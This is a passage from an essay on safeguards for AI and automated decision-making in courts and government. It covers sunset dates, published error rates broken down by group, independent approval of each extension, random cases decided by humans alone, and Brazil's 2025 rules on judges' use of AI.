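The system should switch off on a set date unless someone approves it again. The history of Practice Direction 51O suggests that routine renewals are a weak safeguard. Switching the system off also has to be practical. Relins and Birks point out that money already spent, staff who depend on a tool and public promises of savings all make the tool hard to withdraw. A finance ministry that cuts the budget for human staff at the start of a trial of the system effectively commits itself to keeping the system.

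The institution should publish error rates, based on planted errors and blind second decisions, and say in advance what rate would end the trial. A single average isn't enough, because it can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose software wrongly decides 100 of 10,000 cases, and 90 of those mistakes affect the 1,000 people who write poor English. The published rate would be 1%, but the rate would be 9% for that group and about 0.1% for everyone else.

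Each extension of automation should need fresh approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the savings. Adding a new type of case should count as an extension, and so should reducing the time a reviewer spends on each draft. The people giving approval also need to see the error rates, which British MPs did not have when they debated automatic convictions.

An institution could preserve human skill by sending a random tenth of its cases to people who decide them without AI. At the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, that would be about 1,200 contested appeals a year, or roughly one a week for each of its 21 part-time adjudicators. It is unclear whether one a week is enough practice. The same cases would show how often humans and software disagree, and would keep a working alternative in place in case the software had to be switched off. But chance would determine who got a human judge, which some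 litigants would resent.

None of the systems described so far meets all these conditions. Virginia tested its risk scores in a pilot before using them statewide, and its judges kept deciding cases themselves. WISeR has an end date. Estonia publishes how many payment orders it grants, but that count doesn't show how many were wrong.

Brazil has gone further in regulating how judges use AI. It has a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges each issue an average of nine decisions per working day. Briggs describes rules from March 2025 that require judges to complete training before using AI in their work and strongly encourage them to use tools the courts provide. Judges can choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use. Those records could let researchers compare decisions made with and without AI, provided judges don't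 use private chatbots on their own phones.
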